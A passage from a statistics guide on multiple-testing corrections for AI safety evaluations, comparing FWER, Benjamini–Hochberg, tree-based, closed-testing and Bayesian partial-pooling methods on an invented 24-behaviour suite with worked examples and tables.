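| The new model gives weapons advice more often in use | A probability sample of real conversations in a realistic environment |
| Nobody can get weapons advice from the model | No finite set of prompts |

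An evaluator who wants to make claims about both attacks and ordinary use should keep the two kinds of prompts in separate trees. Pooling 600 hand-written attacks with 600 sampled conversations gives a failure rate that describes neither attacks nor ordinary use. If she plans to report a deterioration in either tree, she can test each tree at the 0.025 level, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The tree of sampled conversations will need far more prompts, because ordinary users rarely trigger serious failures.

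## When another error measure or model serves better

The procedures described so far control the FWER, the chance of making even one false claim. This is the right limit when a single false claim can have serious consequences. A false finding about weapons advice can delay a release or mislead a regulator even if the other nine findings in the report are true. Controlling the FWER also protects people who quote selectively. If the chance of any false claim in a list is at most 5%, the same limit covers every part of the list, so it still applies when a journalist quotes only the finding about deception.

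These procedures miss many real deteriorations, so a different method may be better for an evaluator who will check every finding anyway or who mainly wants to know how much each behaviour changed.

### Limiting the share of false findings

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) of 1995 keeps the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of findings that are false, at or below a chosen limit q. The share counts as zero when there are no findings. The evaluator finds the largest k for which the kth smallest of her m p-values is at most kq/m, and rejects the nulls with the k smallest p-values. BH requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent in certain ways.

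People who prefer to control the false discovery rate use tests to decide what to study next. A team with time to check 20 flagged results can tolerate two false ones, but not ten missed problems. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives a similar reason for choosing Benjamini-Hochberg over Bonferroni in an exploratory analysis.

In the invented suite, BH compares the sixth smallest p-value, 0.058, with 6q/24 = q/4. At q = 0.05 this threshold is 0.0125, and BH flags nothing. At q = 0.25 it is 0.0625, and BH flags all six behaviours in block A. The evaluator can then ask her team to investigate all six, knowing that on average at most a quarter of such flags are false, but she still can't tell a regulator that weapons advice got worse.

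The limit on the FDR applies to the average over many evaluations. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, applies BH at 5% to all its tests on each model and states that among k findings, no more than about 5% are expected to be false. This slightly overstates the guarantee, because an evaluation that made no false findings 19 times out of 20, and only false ones the other time, would also have an FDR of 5%. A judge that makes the same mistake on many behaviours could produce a similar pattern.

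Controlling the FDR also doesn't protect against false findings being quoted selectively. Suppose deception has a p-value of 0.03, and 14 other behaviours have obviously got worse. BH at 5% compares the 15th smallest p-value with 15 × 0.05/24 = 0.031, so it flags deception as well. Holm's threshold for deception would be 0.05/10 = 0.005. The 14 true findings keep the share of false ones low, but they aren't evidence that deception has got worse. A company that wanted to accuse a competitor of deception could therefore loosen the threshold by adding behaviours on which the competitor's model is known to be worse.

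### False discovery rates in a tree

Limiting the share of false findings about behaviours does not limit the share of false findings about blocks. Suppose BH correctly flags the six behaviours in block A and wrongly flags one in block B. Only one of the seven flags is false, but if the evaluator reports that both blocks got worse, half of her findings about blocks are false.

Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Testing hypotheses on a tree*, propose TreeBH, a procedure that limits the error at each level. The evaluator applies BH to the four blocks at q, then applies it inside each rejected block at q times the share of blocks she rejected. At the lower level, this limits the expected share of false findings per block, averaged over the rejected blocks. The proof needs assumptions about how the p-values depend on one another, but a modified version of the procedure works under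 any dependence.

With q = 0.05 and the pooled block tests, TreeBH rejects the null for block A, because the block's p-value of 0.00006 is below 0.05/4. Inside the block she applies BH at 0.05 × 1/4 = 0.0125, and no single behaviour passes. She can therefore make the same claim as with Meinshausen's procedure. If all four blocks had got worse, she could have applied BH inside each at the full 0.05, so TreeBH is most useful when deterioration is widespread. The result also depends on the block test. Bogomolov and colleagues concentrate on Simes p-values, which would give block A a p-value of 0.058, and TreeBH would then reject nothing.

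*On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* counts every rejected node as a finding, including the root and the blocks. Under positive dependence, its level for a single behaviour in the suite is rq/24, where r is the total number of rejections in the tree. Rejecting the root, block A and its six behaviours gives r = 8, so the level is q/3. She can therefore flag all six behaviours at q = 0.18, whereas BH needs 0.234. The gain comes from counting the root and block A, which are much safer findings, so the share of false findings among the single behaviours can exceed q. In the paper's example, which has four leaves, p-values of 0.03 and 0.05 both pass at q = 0.05, whereas Meinshausen's procedure would require each to be at most 0.0125.

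### Counting the true findings in a block

Closed testing planned in advance can show that at least two behaviours in block A got worse, and this bound holds even if the evaluator chose the block after seeing the results. Goeman and Solari proposed such bounds in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* for researchers who want to decide for themselves which findings to follow up.

Goeman and Solari's example from drug safety resembles a safety suite. A trial recorded 16 kinds of side effect, the smallest p-value was 0.02, and neither a familywise correction nor BH rejected anything. Three of the side effects concerned the digestive tract, with p-values of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08. Using closed testing with Fisher's method, Goeman and Solari concluded that at least one of these three was real, and that at least five of the ten side effects with the smallest p-values were real. Both results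 assume that the side effects are independent, which they admit is debatable.

The bound depends heavily on the test used for each group. Pooled tests gave the bound of two for block A. Fisher's method gives zero, because the statistic for the whole suite is 34.1 + 18 × 1.39 = 59.0, below the 65.2 required at 0.05. The Simes method also gives zero, because its p-value for the whole suite is 24 × 0.0585/6 = 0.23.

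The evaluator can get a much better bound by planning a separate closed testing procedure for each of the four blocks, at level 0.0125 each. Three behaviours from block A together have 54 failures against 30, each out of 600, which gives a p-value of 0.003. Two have 36 against 20, each out of 400, which gives a p-value of 0.0133, just above the 0.0125 threshold. She can reject the null for any three behaviours but not for any two, so at most two of the six nulls can be true, and she can claim that **at least four of the six behaviours in block A got worse**, without naming them. She can still choose a group that crosses blocks afterwards and add up the bounds for its parts, but she would probably miss a small rise spread over the whole suite.

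With the Simes method, Goeman, Meijer and colleagues (2016), in *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, give an exact shortcut. Let h be the size of the largest group that closed testing fails to reject. The number of false nulls in a set S is then at least

max over u of 1 − u + (number of p-values in S with h × p ≤ uα), for u from 1 to the size of S.

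Suppose four behaviours have p-values of 0.026, 0.030, 0.033 and 0.50. Holm rejects nothing, because 0.026 is above 0.0125. The Simes test rejects the group with the three largest p-values, since 3 × 0.033/2 = 0.0495, but not the group with the two largest, so h = 2. With u = 2, the first three behaviours all satisfy 2p ≤ 0.10, and the bound is 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, meaning that at least two of those three got worse. Goeman and colleagues note that such gains are rare with few hypotheses and common with many, so this version is better suited to evaluations with hundreds of behaviours. Like BH, it needs independence or certain kinds of positive dependence.

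The same reasoning can measure replication. Heller (2011), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, connects it with earlier methods that give a lower bound on the number of studies in which a finding holds. An evaluator could use these methods to claim that a model got worse in at least three of five languages. But another *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) points out that closed testing tends to have more power to identify single behaviours when it uses Bonferroni-type tests.

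### Estimating every behaviour by partial pooling

HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, estimates how large each effect is and how uncertain the estimate is. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, argue that evaluation data come in nested levels, and that conventional tests become unreliable when a costly agent task yields fewer than 20 results. Their models have the same shape as a tree. Adapted to the suite, one such model is

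- failures ~ Binomial(number of prompts, p), with log(p/(1 − p)) = behaviour effect
- behaviour effect ~ Normal(block effect, σ₁²)
- block effect ~ Normal(overall effect, σ₂²).

The symbol ~ means "follows this distribution". The analyst also chooses *priors*, distributions that describe which values of the overall effect and the spreads σ₁ and σ₂ she considers plausible before seeing the data. Software then estimates all the unknown quantities together. The estimate for each behaviour is a compromise between its own results and those of its block. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

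A simplified version, using the differences between the old and new model, shows the effect on block A. Suppose the evaluator's prior for the change in a block's average has a mean of 0 points and a standard deviation of 2, and that behaviours vary around their block's average with a standard deviation of 1. Each observed rise is 4 points, with a standard error of 2.55 (a variance of 6.5).

1. The average of the six rises is 4, with a variance of (6.5 + 1)/6 = 1.25. The prior variance is 2² = 4. Weighting by the inverse of the variances gives a block estimate of 4 × (1/1.25)/(1/1.25 + 1/4) = 3.05 points.
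2. Weapons advice puts a weight of 1/(1 + 6.5) = 0.13 on its own result and 0.87 on the block estimate, which gives 0.13 × 4 + 0.87 × 3.05 = 3.17 points.

The 95% interval for weapons advice runs from 0.7 to 5.6 points. Under this model, the probability that weapons advice got worse is about 99%. None of the FWER procedures could support this claim about a single behaviour. The probability depends on the assumption that the behaviours in a block change together. The table shows the results when she assumes a larger spread, or when only weapons advice rises, from 10 failures to 30.

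| Assumed spread within a block | Weapons advice, if all six rise by 4 points | Weapons advice, if it alone rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.2 (0.7 to 5.6) | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.2) |
| 3 points | 3.3 (−0.6 to 7.3) | 5.4 (1.1 to 9.7) |
| No pooling | 4.0 (−1.0 to 9.0) | 10.0 (4.1 to 15.9) |

With a spread of 1 point, the model shrinks a threefold rise in weapons advice to almost nothing. A full analysis estimates the spread from the data, but six behaviours per block contain little information about it, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that priors are subjective by arguing that analysts state them openly, so others can criticise them. An evaluator should at least repeat the analysis with a wider spread before deciding that a lone rise is noise.

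Luettgau and colleagues also state that HiBayES needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates all the parameters at once. The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement says the same about adding more models or benchmarks. Partial pooling removes some false alarms by shrinking extreme results, but it does not limit the FWER to any stated level.

Their rule for comparing two models requires strong evidence to conclude that the models differ, but little to conclude that they perform equivalently. They conclude that the models differ if their 95% intervals do not overlap. For two equally wide intervals, the difference must be at least 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 times its standard error, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.003 and is nearly as strict as Bonferroni for 24 behaviours. But the models count as equivalent if one interval lies completely inside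 the other. In block B, each model failed on 10 of 200 prompts, so their intervals would be about the same and they would count as equivalent. They would also count as equivalent if each had failed on 1 of only 20 prompts. A claim of safety needs a non-inferiority margin, which the evaluator can also use with a Bayesian interval for the difference.

### The cost of missed harms

Strict control of false alarms makes missed harms more likely. For safety data from drug trials, the FDA advised in 1998 that corrections for multiplicity are appropriate but "the Type II error is usually of more concern". It also accepted p-values as a way to flag differences that deserve further attention.

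*A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals* (Carragher, 2015) measured this trade-off in 500 simulated trials with 450 patients per group. Each trial recorded 45 kinds of side effect, grouped by body system, and the drug truly raised the rate of nine of them.

| Method | Real effects missed, of 4,500 | False flags in 500 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 126 | 682 |
| Bonferroni | 1,242 | 12 |
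| BH | 478 | 114 |
| Double FDR | 183 | 72 |
| Bayesian hierarchy, with exact zeros | 197 | 9 |
| Bayesian hierarchy, without exact zeros | 8 | 582 |

Double FDR applies BH to select body systems and then again to the side effects within them, as *JSM 2017 type 1 error control* (2017) describes. *Accounting for multiplicities in assessing drug safety* (Berry and Berry, 2004) introduced the Bayesian model with exact zeros, which allows for the possibility that a drug has no effect on a given side effect. The model also treats a raised rate as more credible when other side effects in the same body system are up. A similar model without exact zeros raised more than one false alarm per trial. The published HiBayES models have no exact zeros either, so an evaluator should simulate how often their model raises false alarms before relying on it.

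Seven of the nine real effects were in one body system, which favours methods that use groups. The methods differed less when Carragher simulated independent side effects. The 95% cut-off for the Bayesian models was also arbitrary. With 1,100 patients per group, even Bonferroni missed only 14 effects, so more data can remove most of the conflict.

The next table shows the same trade-off in the invented suite when the true rates in block A rise from 5% to 9% and the other 18 behaviours stay the same.

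| Level for each behaviour | Chance of detecting each rise | Average number of false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0021 (Bonferroni) | 10% | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 47% | 0.9 |
| 0.20 | 77% | 3.6 |

Choosing a level implies a judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed harm. A result at the Bonferroni threshold, 2.865 standard errors, is about 26 times as likely if the rate rose from 5% to 9% as if it stayed at 5%. If one behaviour in four usually gets worse, the odds of a real rise are 1 to 3 before the run and about 9 to 1 after such a result. An evaluator who ignores anything weaker is therefore treating a false alarm as about nine times as bad as a missed harm. That may be reasonable for a public accusation, but it makes little sense for an internal check that takes a day. If only one behaviour in 24 usually gets worse, the same threshold implies that the two errors are about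 equally bad.

She can use a loose threshold for screening and a strict one for publication. Screening all 24 behaviours at 0.20 flags about eight on average, including 4.6 of the six real rises. She then runs 1,000 fresh prompts on each flagged behaviour and tests each one at 0.05/8. Each real rise has about a 0.77 × 0.84 = 65% chance of passing both stages, and the FWER of the published claims is still at most 5%. The two stages take about 13,000 prompts per model. If she instead spread those prompts evenly over the 24 behaviours and applied Bonferroni once, she would detect each real rise only 39% of the time.

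### Matching the procedure to the purpose

| Purpose | Error to avoid most | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Certifying an unsafe model | Test every critical claim of safety at 0.05 and require all to pass |
| Regression alarm | Missing a deterioration | Screen at 0.20, or with BH at a loose q, then confirm flags on fresh prompts; use partial pooling to estimate sizes |
| Exploratory red team | Chasing a pattern that is only chance | Closed testing planned in advance, with bounds for groups chosen later; e-values if the stopping point is open |
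| Public comparison | Any false accusation | Control the FWER at 0.05 with separate trees and two tests per block, or with Holm if only single behaviours matter |
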